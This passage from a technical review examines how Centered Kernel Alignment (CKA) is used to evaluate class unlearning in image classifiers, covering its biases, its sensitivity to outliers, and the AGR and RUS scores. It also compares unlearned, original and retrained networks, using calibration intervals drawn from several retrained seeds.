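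*Erased, but Not Gone* measures the movement of the class separately. It subtracts the class's average feature vector in the original model from its average in the unlearned model, does the same for a retrained model, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two shifts. This uses the class averages, which centring removes. Unlike CKA, the cosine changes if the retrained network's features are reordered, so using it to compare separately trained networks requires more care.

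When several classes are forgotten, the distances between their centres affect the score. For example, airplane and truck might each have four images arranged in the pattern of X, with one pattern centred at (−5, 0) and the other at (5, 0). If an unlearning method moves both patterns to (0, 0) without altering either, CKA is 1 on each class alone but 0.03 on all eight images together, because the gap between the classes accounted for almost all of the original variance. If the method instead moved both classes by the same vector, the joint score would be 1. Even with 100 forgotten classes, CKA shows only how those classes lie relative to one another, and their position relative to the kept classes affects the score only indirectly.

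Including images from the kept classes solves that problem but makes the score less sensitive to changes in the forgotten class. Consider a ten-class network with complete neural collapse and an equal number of images per class, with features scaled so that ‖XᵀX‖ is 3 for one image per class. If unlearning places every airplane exactly on the ship centre, ‖YᵀY‖ is 3.2 and ‖XᵀY‖² is 8.8, so CKA is 8.8 / 9.6 = 0.92. Moving the airplanes to the centre of all the classes instead gives 0.94. Moving them three times as far from that centre as they were originally gives 0.63, even though any linear probe could still identify them. The score therefore falls much more when the class moves away from the others than when it merges with one of them.

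### Large directions, outliers and small changes

The reason lies in how CKA weights the features. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite it in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the features vary most, second most and so on:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ λ′ⱼ²))

For the first network, λᵢ is the variance along component i (up to a constant) and uᵢ is the list of the images' positions along it, scaled to length one. The primed symbols are the same quantities for the second network. Each pair of components counts in proportion to the product of its variances. If the second network is a copy of the first with some components deleted, the formula reduces to

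CKA = √(sum of λ² over the kept components / sum of λ² over all components)

*Geometric Stability* (2026) tested this on synthetic features whose variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Deleting the first component lowered linear CKA from 1.0 to 0.27, close to the 0.28 the formula gives. If every component except the first were deleted instead, the formula gives a CKA of 0.96, even though this would remove 39% of the variance and all the information those components carried.

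The second case is more worrying for unlearning. A trace of the airplane class along a low-variance direction hardly affects CKA, but a linear probe can amplify that direction as much as necessary. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding by Ding and colleagues that removing low-variance components left CKA nearly unchanged even when it significantly reduced probe accuracy.

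Small changes of any kind also barely lower CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to study language models, derives a bound in which 1 − CKA grows with the square of the change in the features, so halving the change cuts 1 − CKA to about a quarter. This is because CKA is at its maximum when the two tables agree, and its curve is flat there. The features can therefore differ by a non-negligible amount even when CKA is 0.99.

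Davari and colleagues studied the opposite failure, a low CKA between features that work equally well. Their main theorem gives the limit of CKA as the features of some images move ever further in one direction while the rest stay fixed. If only one of n images moves, and it started at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is roughly √d / n. Here d is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², which estimates how many directions the features effectively use. With 10,000 images and d = 10, one outlier can reduce CKA to about 0.0003.

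An experiment tested the theory on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using the features of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output. Flat boundaries separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. When one whole class was moved in a direction that did not cross these boundaries, CKA between the original and the moved features soon dropped close to zero, though the same linear classifier still sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image had a similar effect, but only over a much longer distance.

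In another experiment, they trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its layers. They could make all the layers score as similar or all score as different, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.4% and 85.5%. They also produced grids of scores in the shape of a Christmas tree and a goblin. In the network whose layers they had made similar, a group of images from one class had moved away from all the other images, although the training had not specified this change.

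Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA, and they note that many applications may never involve such transformations. Class unlearning is more likely to involve them, because its purpose is to move one class relative to the others. A method that pushes the forgotten class away from the kept ones could lower CKA sharply while leaving the class easy to find. A fall in CKA after unlearning therefore shows that the features have changed, but not that the network has forgotten the class.

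Later papers reach compatible conclusions by different methods. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that CKA can change even when the order of all the distances between images stays the same, so that every image keeps its nearest neighbours. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two identical sets of features can lower their CKA. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses linear CKA only to describe overall geometry and warns against treating it as a proxy for linear separability. It also reports a more favourable result from 2025, that linear CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree on average over many possible tasks. That average may be high even if the networks differ on one of the tasks, such as recognising airplanes.

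### Too few images

The standard estimate of CKA is biased upward when there are few images relative to features. Every image has a positive similarity with itself in both networks, so the diagonals of the two n × n similarity tables agree to some extent regardless of what the networks have learned. When there are few images and many features, unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries are close to zero and the diagonal contributes most of the estimate, whereas with many images it is only a tiny part of the table.

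Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated tables of random numbers. When both have p columns, it simplifies to p / (p + n + 1). Applied to typical forget sets, it gives these values:

| Images | n | Features | CKA of unrelated random features |
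|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class, training | 5,000 | 512 | 0.09 |
| One CIFAR-10 class, test | 1,000 | 512 | 0.34 |
| One CIFAR-100 class, test | 100 | 512 | 0.84 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, validation | 5,000 | 2,048 | 0.29 |
| One ImageNet class, validation | 50 | 2,048 | 0.98 |

These values assume random features that vary equally in every direction. Real features vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but the ranking of the rows is still a fair guide to where chance alone inflates the score most. An uncorrected score on 50 images of one ImageNet class could be high even if the features being compared are almost unrelated.

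The correction removes the diagonal from both tables and adjusts the centring to match. Debiased CKA averages about zero for unrelated features and can range from −1 to 1, so a slightly negative score is valid. Murphy and colleagues used both versions of CKA to compare the features of two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. The uncorrected score barely changed when the researchers shuffled the scans so that scans and images no longer matched. The debiased score was positive for some brain areas when the scans were matched to the right images, and zero after shuffling.

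Shuffling can also serve as the correction. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of one table many times, compute CKA each time, and take a high percentile τ of the results as the new zero. A raw score s becomes (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. The result closely matches the analytic correction for CKA. They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, whose raw CKA had seemed to rise as the language models improved. After correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the ranking of the language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, so much of the apparent trend came from the size of the networks.

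Their method assumes that the images are interchangeable, and they warn that grouped data need restricted shuffles. Images divided into classes are grouped data. Shuffling across a forget set of 100 classes tests whether the two networks have anything in common, including how the classes are arranged. Shuffling only within each class tests whether they have anything in common beyond that arrangement. Neither test shows whether an unlearned model is as close to a retrained model as it should be, because that depends on how much retrained models differ from one another.

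Using only some of the features introduces a different bias. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar et al., 2025) shows that the usual debiased estimate is then too low on average. It is about half the true value when the effective dimensionality of the features equals the number of features sampled. The paper offers an estimator that corrects for sampling of both inputs and features, which is useful to brain researchers because they can record only a few of the neurons. An evaluator with access to a network's weights can avoid the feature-sampling bias by using all 512 penultimate features.

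### What to state with a CKA score

To compute CKA, the evaluator first chooses a layer. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have similar early layers but different later ones. Davari and colleagues found high CKA in the early layers even between a trained network and one with random weights, so a high score there doesn't show whether a network has forgotten a class. Kim and colleagues and *Erased, but Not Gone* both use the features just before the head, which is the sensible default. The evaluator should choose the layer in advance. Gröger and colleagues show that searching many pairs of layers and reporting the best match raises the score even for unrelated networks.

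A report should also state which classes the images come from, in what proportions, and whether the network trained on them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that the error from a uniform random sample shrinks as the sample grows, whereas a skewed sample converges to a different score, so adding more images with the same skew doesn't help. Kim and colleagues compute part of their evaluation on other datasets, including one of 200 bird species, so those scores reflect how the networks arrange many classes not defined by the forget or retain set.

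Sample size affects the stability of linear CKA as well as its bias. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models stabilized at about 10,000 ImageNet images, ten per class. That figure is for images spread over 1,000 classes and may not apply to the scatter within one class.

The report should also name the estimator and confirm that the features were centred. The estimator can be standard, debiased or minibatch. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) introduced the minibatch version for layers whose activations over the whole dataset don't fit in memory. A complete description can be as short as "debiased linear CKA, centred penultimate features, all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test airplanes".

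## Comparing an unlearned model with the original and the retrained model

CKA compares two networks, so a study of unlearning has to choose which model to compare with the unlearned one. Comparing it with the original model shows how much the method changed the features, while comparing it with a retrained model shows whether the features match those learned without the class. *Erased, but Not Gone* makes this distinction explicitly, but other papers treat low similarity to the original and high similarity to the retrained model as two signs of the same success.

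No method can fully achieve both low similarity to the original model and high similarity to the retrained one, because those two models are similar to each other. When Kim and colleagues removed 100 random classes from ImageNet, the CKA between the two models was 0.88. An unlearned model that matched the retrained model perfectly would therefore also score 0.88 against the original. *AI Engram* (2026) plots one similarity against the other and places the ideal in the corner where similarity to the original is low and similarity to the retrained model is high. The real target is the point where the retrained model itself would fall, which may lie well away from that corner.

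CKA is the cosine of an angle, and the angles between three models obey the triangle inequality. The CKA of 0.88 between the original and retrained models corresponds to an angle of 28°. If the unlearned model's CKA with the original were 0.10, an angle of 84°, it would be at least 56° from the retrained model, and the CKA between those two could be no higher than 0.56.

*Erase at the Core*, which also removes 100 ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50, treats lower CKA with the original as better. The retrained model's CKA with the original was 0.86. Pseudo-labelling scored 0.96, so it changed the features less than retraining did. Random labelling had the lowest score, 0.03, but its accuracy on the retain set was only 9.56%. The paper's own method, EC, applies a contrastive unlearning loss and an ordinary classification loss at several depths of the network. It scored 0.39. If these scores come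 from a single layer, the triangle inequality limits EC's CKA with the retrained model to at most 0.80, below the original's 0.86, so on those images EC is further from the retrained model than the original is. The paper also evaluates EC with other measures, but EC's low CKA with the original is not evidence that it resembles the retrained model.

### Nine methods on 100 ImageNet classes

Kim and colleagues made both comparisons for nine methods: fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient ascent, random labelling, pseudo-labelling, SalUn, DUCK, contrastive unlearning, SCRUB and SCAR. Like DUCK, SCAR moves the features of forgotten images toward the nearest wrong class, but its distance measure accounts for the spread of each class.

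All nine methods produced features more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. The features from gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn were very different from both, and all three methods had retain accuracies below 20%, so they had damaged the encoder as a whole.

Greater similarity to the original model than to the retrained one is weaker evidence that unlearning failed than it may seem. An unlearned model starts from the original's weights, whereas the retrained model comes from a separate training run, and even two runs on identical data give a CKA below 1. Checking whether unlearning moved the features toward the retrained model at all is more informative.

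The published scores make this possible. They come from three datasets that were not used to train the networks:

- Office-Home has about 15,500 pictures of objects in 65 classes, including photographs, clip art and product images.
- CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.
- DomainNet-126 has 126 classes of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches.

On each dataset, Kim and colleagues computed the CKA between the unlearned and retrained models. They also measured how useful the features were for recognising the new classes, with a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier. It stores the features of 80% of the images, and labels each remaining image by a majority vote among the five stored images with the most similar features. The two results give a score called AGR, short for "average gap of representation-based metrics":

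AGR = (1 − G) × C

G is the absolute difference in k-NN accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models, and C is their CKA, both averaged over the three datasets. A second score, H-LR, is the harmonic mean of AGR and AGL, the accuracy score described earlier:

H-LR = 2 / (1/AGL + 1/AGR)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a high H-LR requires both to be high.

Kim and colleagues leave the original model's scores blank in their table, but readers can calculate them from the other numbers reported. The table also includes a version of the original model with its outputs for the 100 forgotten classes masked.

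| Model | k-NN gap, points | CKA with retrained | AGR | AGL | H-LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (calculated) | 3.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Original, outputs masked (calculated) | 3.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 3.8 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| DUCK | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| SCRUB | 3.0 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.0 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

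The paper's text calls pseudo-labelling the best method, although its own table puts DUCK slightly ahead.

A model that has forgotten nothing already has an AGR of 0.81, so an AGR of 0.84 is only a slight improvement. Pseudo-labelling raised the average CKA with the retrained model from 0.846 to 0.869, about 15% of the way to a perfect match. This small increase is larger than the variation between repeated runs, so it is probably real. DUCK raised the average CKA by about as much. The other seven methods all produced models that were less similar to the retrained model than the original was.

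Fine-tuning is a direct example of the problem. On ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, two newer kinds of image network, it had the highest AGR of the methods tested, although it still recognised 79.4% and 63.4% of the forget set, respectively. The printed AGR values for these networks do not quite match the printed CKA and k-NN figures, but fine-tuning ranks first whether AGR is taken as printed or recalculated from those figures.

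H-LR rules out a model that still recognises the forgotten classes, because such a model has a very low AGL. But it fails to exclude forgetting confined to the head, even though it is intended to catch superficial forgetting. Masking the original model's outputs, a purely superficial edit, gives an H-LR of about 0.88, higher than seven of the nine methods and just below pseudo-labelling and DUCK.

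Kim and colleagues also used H-LR to guide their choice of settings, which gave the methods some advantage. Computing H-LR requires a retrained model, so someone who lacked the resources to retrain would have had to choose the settings another way.

### Removing classes that resemble the test images

The original model scores so well because removing 100 random classes barely changes what an ImageNet network learns. If the forget set contains one kind of sparrow, the retain set still contains many other birds, so the retrained encoder learns much the same bird features. Kim and colleagues therefore designed a harder test, *Top Class-wise Forgetting*, in which the forgotten classes are those most similar to the evaluation dataset.

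To choose the ImageNet classes, they averaged the encoder's features over each ImageNet class and each class of the evaluation dataset, then ranked the ImageNet classes by the cosine similarity of these averages. For Office-Home, they took the closest match for each of its 65 classes and added the 35 next most similar ImageNet classes. They then computed AGR on the matching dataset alone.

In the table below, the original model's AGR values were calculated from the published results, as was everything in the last row except the k-NN and CKA figures. The first row shows averages over the three datasets.

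| Classes removed | k-NN accuracy, original | k-NN accuracy, retrained | CKA, original and retrained | AGR, original | AGR, pseudo-labelling | AGR, DUCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 69.2% | 65.4% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 100 like DomainNet | 84.0% | 80.6% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 100 like Office-Home | 80.3% | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 100 like CUB | 43.4% | 23.9% | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
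| 300 like CUB | 43.4% | 14.0% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The best test removes the 100 most bird-like classes. The retrained network's features then reach 23.9% accuracy on CUB, compared with 43.4% for the original's. Leaving the original model unchanged now scores 0.56, which leaves much more room to tell methods apart. The DomainNet version is barely harder than removing random classes, perhaps because its 126 classes cover such varied objects that the remaining ImageNet classes can replace most of what was lost.

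The harder test also reveals a failure that accuracy does not show. Pseudo-labelling has an AGL of 0.94 whether the 100 classes are random or bird-like, but its AGR falls from 0.84 for random classes to 0.65 for bird-like ones. The unlearned network's features still give 37.3% accuracy on CUB, 13.4 points more than the retrained network's, so it has kept much of the knowledge of birds that the retrained network never acquired.

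Contrastive unlearning did far worse. Its AGR fell from 0.78 with random classes to 0.09 with Office-Home classes and 0.05 with CUB classes. This may be due more to the settings than to the method, because Kim and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for random classes. Its CKA with the retrained model was 0.10 when they removed 100 Office-Home-like classes but recovered to 0.85 when they removed 200, which would be surprising if the method itself could not handle related classes.

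### The Representation Unlearning Score

Kim and colleagues compare features on new datasets. Le and colleagues instead compute CKA separately on the forget set and the retain set, then combine the two results into a Representation Unlearning Score (RUS). The score has two versions, one using the original model as the reference and one using the retrained model.

Let Fₒ and Rₒ be the unlearned model's CKA with the original on the forget set and the retain set, and let Fᵣ and Rᵣ be its CKA with the retrained model on the same sets. Then

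RUSₒ = 2(1 − Fₒ)Rₒ / ((1 − Fₒ) + Rₒ)

RUSᵣ = 2FᵣRᵣ / (Fᵣ + Rᵣ)

RUSₒ and RUSᵣ are both harmonic means. RUSₒ is high when the features of the forgotten class have changed and those of the kept classes have not. RUSᵣ is high when the features of both the forgotten and kept classes resemble the retrained model's. Le and colleagues intend RUSₒ as a practical substitute when no retrained model is available.

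They tested both on a ResNet-18 with one CIFAR-10 class removed. Boundary Shrink moves the decision boundary around the forgotten class. POUR-D, their own method, trains the encoder so that its features on the forget set match the original features with the class's direction removed. Fine-tuning and a method called FCS also use the retain set.

| Model | Fₒ | Rₒ | RUSₒ | Fᵣ | Rᵣ | RUSᵣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
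| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Retrained | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| FCS | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| POUR-D | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

Among the methods that use only the forget set, POUR-D scores best on both RUSₒ and RUSᵣ. The two versions otherwise rank methods differently, although Le and colleagues write that they show a similar trend. FCS has the lowest RUSₒ of the eight methods in their main comparison but the second-highest RUSᵣ. Gradient ascent has a RUSₒ of 0.79, close to the retrained model's 0.84, but its RUSᵣ of 0.29 is the worst of all. It changed the features of the forgotten class about as much as retraining did, but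 in a different way.

The original model, before any unlearning, has a RUSᵣ of 0.42, level with Boundary Shrink and higher than gradient ascent. On CIFAR-100 it scores 0.68, which FCS equalled and no method beat. POUR-D scored 0.65. By this measure, unlearning one CIFAR-100 class brought no network closer to the retrained model than the original already was.

RUSₒ has the opposite weakness. It reaches its maximum of 1 only if the forgotten class's features have nothing in common with those in the original model, and retraining does not achieve this. POUR-D scores 0.85 and the retrained model 0.84, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs. A method could score well above both only by changing the forgotten class's features more than retraining does.

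The third dataset, PathMNIST, is an extreme case. It contains images of tissue, which Le and colleagues classified by training a new head on an encoder already trained on ImageNet. They trained only the head for the retrained model too, so its encoder is identical to the original's. The retrained model's Fₒ is therefore 1 and its RUSₒ is 0, although the paper leaves the RUSₒ entry blank. POUR-D scored 0.63, the highest of the methods tested. A high score may be desirable for someone who wants the tissue type to become unrecognisable, but the encoder had never trained on the tissue images, so it had nothing to forget if forgetting means matching a retrained model.

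All of these forget-set scores come from a single class, so they cannot measure whether that class moved relative to the others. In a supplementary test on airplanes, SalUn's Fₒ was 0.28, about the same as the retrained model's in the main table. But in Jeon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, SalUn kept nearly all the information that separates the original from a retrained model. The settings differ, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the low Fₒ is no reason to think SalUn removed the class.

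### Movement toward the retrained model

*Erased, but Not Gone* compares unlearned networks with several retrained models and reports the average CKA. In a test that removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, the original network scored 0.580 on the forget set, and a further retrained model, kept out of the reference group, scored 0.800. SCRUB (0.517) and Boundary Shrink (0.443) made the network less similar to the retrained models. SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the forget set, raised the score to 0.603. POUR-D raised it to 0.630, a little under a quarter of the way from the original's score to the held-out model's.

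A score of 0.630 is much easier to interpret when it is expressed as progress from the original model's score toward the retrained model's score. This also makes it obvious when a method has moved the score in the wrong direction.

The paper also reports the cosine between the average feature shifts that unlearning and retraining produce, both measured from the original model. On the forget set, the cosine was 0.925 for SCRUB and 0.956 for the held-out retrained model. On the retain set, it was −0.280 for SCRUB and 0.543 for the held-out retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* concludes that unlearning moves the features of forgotten images in roughly the right direction but moves those of retained images in the wrong direction.

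Both numbers need careful interpretation because the two shifts start from the same point. If the forgotten class has much shorter feature vectors in both models, both shifts point from the original average back toward zero, and their cosine is close to 1 regardless of where each model places the class. The shared starting point also affects the retain-set benchmark. If the averages of three separately trained networks differ only by random, mutually perpendicular offsets of equal length, the cosine between the shifts from one network to the other two is exactly 0.5. The held-out model's 0.543 is close to that, so it may reflect little more than separate training runs. An unlearned model continues from the original's run, so there is no reason to expect it to reproduce this value.

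### Which layers change

The scores so far mostly describe the features just before the head. Comparing the networks layer by layer shows how far the changes extend into earlier layers.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* used CKA to compare unlearned ResNet-18 models with the originals on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, removing each of ten classes in turn. After unlearning with random labels, the first three of the network's four stages kept a CKA of about 0.9 or higher with the original, and most of the change was in the fourth. The result was nearly the same whether the method updated the weights that SalUn selects, an equal number of randomly chosen weights, or all the weights.

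The gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would alter the error fastest, explains this. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient for the forget set fell in the last two stages and the head, with only about 9% in the third stage. The gradient for the retain set was just as concentrated, at about 95%, so the pattern comes from the trained network and has little to do with which class is being forgotten. One version of the experiment froze the last stage and the head, so only earlier layers could change. The network could still stop predicting the class, but a linear classifier could separate it from the others, so changing earlier layers is not enough to remove a class.

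Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, found the same pattern in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. They compared each pair of the original, retrained and unlearned models on CIFAR-100, using fine-tuning and NegGrad+ as the unlearning methods. In every pair, the early layers stayed very similar, and the larger differences appeared in the later blocks and the final normalisation layer. The differences were concentrated near the end of ViT-Small but built up more gradually in Swin-Tiny, which merges patches in stages.

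Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about class unlearning. The forget set was 3,000 individual images, so the retrained model still learned every class. All three models also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which helps keep their early layers similar.

Comparing the original model with the retrained one shows that retraining left the early layers almost unchanged. A high CKA between the unlearned and original models in those layers is therefore not a sign of failure, and averaging CKA over all the layers would dilute the differences that matter. Methods such as EC deliberately reduce similarity to the original at intermediate depths. If retraining changes those layers little, such methods may be removing more than retraining would.

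Zhao and colleagues conclude that successful unlearning does not require the internal features of a retrained model, which conflicts with the approach of Kim and colleagues. Compared layer by layer, their unlearned models were not necessarily more similar to the retrained model than the original was. Yet NegGrad+, applied in turn to images the network had memorised weakly, moderately and strongly, scored 0.93 on ViT-Small and 0.98 on Swin-Tiny in an accuracy test similar to AGL, while the original models scored 0.62 and 0.67. The conclusion follows only if success means matching the retrained model's outputs, a definition that someone worried about what others could extract from the features would reject.

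### When no retrained model is available

Kim and colleagues computed AGR in only 38 seconds, but it requires a retrained model, which is rarely available outside research. They suggest using CKA with the original model instead, but acknowledge that how to evaluate unlearning reliably without a retrained model remains an open problem.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows in advance what the score should be. On the forget set, CKA between the original and retrained models was 0.26 for one CIFAR-10 class in Le and colleagues' experiments and 0.58 in *Erased, but Not Gone*. It was 0.60 for one CIFAR-100 class and 0.86 for 100 ImageNet classes. A score of 0.6 between the unlearned model and the original could therefore mean too little change, too much or about the right amount.

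A score very close to 1 against the original model is more informative. If the last layer before the head has barely changed but forget accuracy is zero, the head is probably responsible for most of the forgetting. This is a reason to test the features with a linear probe, which needs no retrained model. It does not prove under-forgetting, because retraining without a class that has many close relatives may also change the features very little.

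Low CKA with the original model can come from general damage, as Kim and colleagues found when they added random noise during pseudo-labelling. At low noise levels the features stayed much the same. At a level of 0.1, CKA with the original collapsed, but so did CKA with the retrained model and k-NN accuracy on Office-Home. Without the other two measurements, the noise would have looked like very effective unlearning. Evaluators should therefore also check for general damage by computing CKA with the original on the retain set or k-NN accuracy on unrelated images, though neither measurement can show that the forgotten class has changed in the right way.

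One could also choose a method and its settings on a public dataset, where retraining is practical, and then use them on the private one. The contrastive unlearning results suggest that the settings may not transfer well. Settings that gave an AGR of 0.78 for 100 random ImageNet classes gave 0.05 for 100 bird-like classes, with the same network and training data.

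## How much retrained models differ from one another

A CKA score against a retrained model depends partly on that model's random seed, because different seeds produce different features. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, CIFAR-10 networks retrained without airplanes have an average CKA of about 0.80 with one another on airplane images. An unlearned network that scored 0.80 against them would be as similar to them as they are to one another, so the target is about 0.80 rather than 1.

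The choice of ceiling changes how much progress a method seems to make. Pseudo-labelling raised the score on ImageNet from 0.846 to 0.869, which is 15% of the way to 1. If two retrained ImageNet networks scored only 0.90 against each other (an invented figure), the same rise would cover 43% of the distance to that ceiling.

The formal definition of unlearning avoids this problem because it compares distributions of networks. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) notes that versions of the definition commonly include a "publish" step, which turns each network into another quantity before the comparison. Researchers can then test whether unlearning and retraining produce the same distribution of answers, features or similarity scores.

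### Ten networks retrained without airplanes

*Erased, but Not Gone* measures how much CKA varies between retrained networks. It uses ten ResNet-18 networks, each trained with its own seed on the nine kept classes of CIFAR-10, and an eleventh as a control. Across the 45 pairs among the ten, the reference interval for CKA is 0.777 to 0.836 on airplanes, the removed class, and 0.914 to 0.936 on the kept classes. The networks probably agree more on the kept classes because training forces them all to separate those classes but doesn't determine how they arrange airplanes.

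Each network appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so one odd network would distort nine scores. The experimenters therefore resampled whole networks rather than pairs, 10,000 times. The "outside rate" of a tested network appears to be the share of resamples in which its score falls outside the interval. A rate of at least 95% counts as "detected", meaning the network differs measurably from retrained ones. A rate of at most 5% counts as "no signature", and anything in between is "inconclusive".

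The table gives the average CKA with the ten retrained networks. All five unlearning methods in the table have a forget accuracy of zero. Amnesiac, the only one not yet introduced, usually means a short round of training on the forget set with random labels.

| Model | Forget-set CKA | Outside rate | Retain-set CKA | Outside rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for retrained pairs | 0.777–0.836 | – | 0.914–0.936 | – |
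| Eleventh retrained network | 0.800 | 0.09% | 0.926 | 0.1% |
| Original | 0.580 | – | 0.916 | – |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 100% | 0.915 | 67.37% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 100% | 0.897 | 100% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 100% | 0.819 | 100% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 100% | 0.786 | 100% |
| UNSIR | 0.017 | 100% | 0.044 | 100% |

On the airplanes, POUR-P's score is 0.15 below the bottom of an interval only 0.06 wide. POUR-D, the best of the seven methods tested, scores only slightly higher, at 0.630. Seed variation cannot explain gaps of that size.

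On the kept classes, the original network scores 0.916, which is inside the interval, and every unlearning method scores lower. Learning the airplane class had hardly changed how the network arranged the other nine classes, so unlearning could only damage that arrangement. POUR-P did very little damage, but UNSIR severely damaged the encoder.

The paper describes its retrained networks as trained from scratch but, according to a note to the training settings, the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. If all eleven started from the same pretrained weights, they are probably more alike than networks started from independent random weights would be. The interval would then be too high for a study that retrains from random weights, and the figure of 0.777 can't be assumed to apply to other set-ups.

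### The direction and size of the change

A low CKA shows that a network differs from retrained ones, but not how it came to differ. The directional test examines this using the cosine introduced earlier, which compares the average feature shift from unlearning with the average shift from retraining.

The raw cosines are hard to judge, so calibration helps a good deal. Among retrained networks, the interval is 0.934 to 0.960 on the airplanes but 0.439 to 0.654 on the kept classes. Retrained networks place the average airplane similarly but differ much more in where they place the kept classes, so a cosine of 0.5 on the kept classes is normal.

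SCRUB's result is "detected" on both the airplanes and the kept classes, although its cosine falls outside the interval by very different amounts. On the airplanes, it is outside by less than 0.01, with an outside rate of 99.19%. On the kept classes, it is negative, far below any value that retraining produced. The eleventh retrained network's cosine on the airplanes is inside the interval but near its upper end, and its result is "inconclusive", with an outside rate of 17.96%.

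On the airplanes, SCRUB moved the average feature vector 1.07 times as far as retraining did, and POUR-P moved it 1.09 times as far. On the kept classes, the ratios were 4.6 for SCRUB, 2.6 for SSD, 7.3 for UNSIR and 0.76 for POUR-P. A long shift is not necessarily harmful, because the head can change its offsets to compensate for a movement shared by all images. SCRUB's retain accuracy was 98.98%, slightly above the retrained network's. However, its retain-set CKA was 0.819, which shows that the relations between images also changed, since CKA centres the features and a shared movement alone would not have lowered it.

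The table with these lengths also shows the problem with relying on one reference. Amnesiac's cosine on the kept classes is 0.432 in that table but averages 0.278 over the ten retrained networks, most likely because the table uses a single retrained model.

The remaining two diagnostics apply CKA separately to two parts of the airplane features, one along the direction in which retraining shifts the average airplane feature vector and the other perpendicular to it. Along that direction, each model gives each image a single number, so CKA with centring is the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. For pairs of retrained models, the interval is 0.654 to 0.793 along the direction and 0.767 to 0.835 perpendicular to it. All seven methods fall outside both intervals.

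CKA might be low along any single direction because each image is reduced to one number, so the experimenters repeated the calculation along 100 random directions and along the 45 directions that separate one retrained network from another. For POUR-P and POUR-D, agreement was lower along the retraining direction than in either control, and higher than in both perpendicular to it. The paper presents this as evidence that unlearning leaves a structured residue. The original network has the same pattern, though, so a simpler reading is that these two methods left in place most of the difference that existed before unlearning. SCRUB and SSD show the pattern only relative to the retrained pairs, and UNSIR and Amnesiac differ from retraining almost everywhere.

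### Why falling inside the interval proves little

A network outside the interval differs from retrained ones by more than random seeds explain. A result inside the interval shows only that this diagnostic did not detect such a difference, and the paper states that this certifies neither complete forgetting nor privacy.

The network constructed earlier is a retrained network with a fixed vector added to every airplane's features. Adding the vector leaves both CKA scores unchanged, so the network passes both tests even if the vector is long enough for a linear probe to identify the airplanes easily. Only the directional test might detect the vector, and only if the vector changes the direction of the average shift enough.

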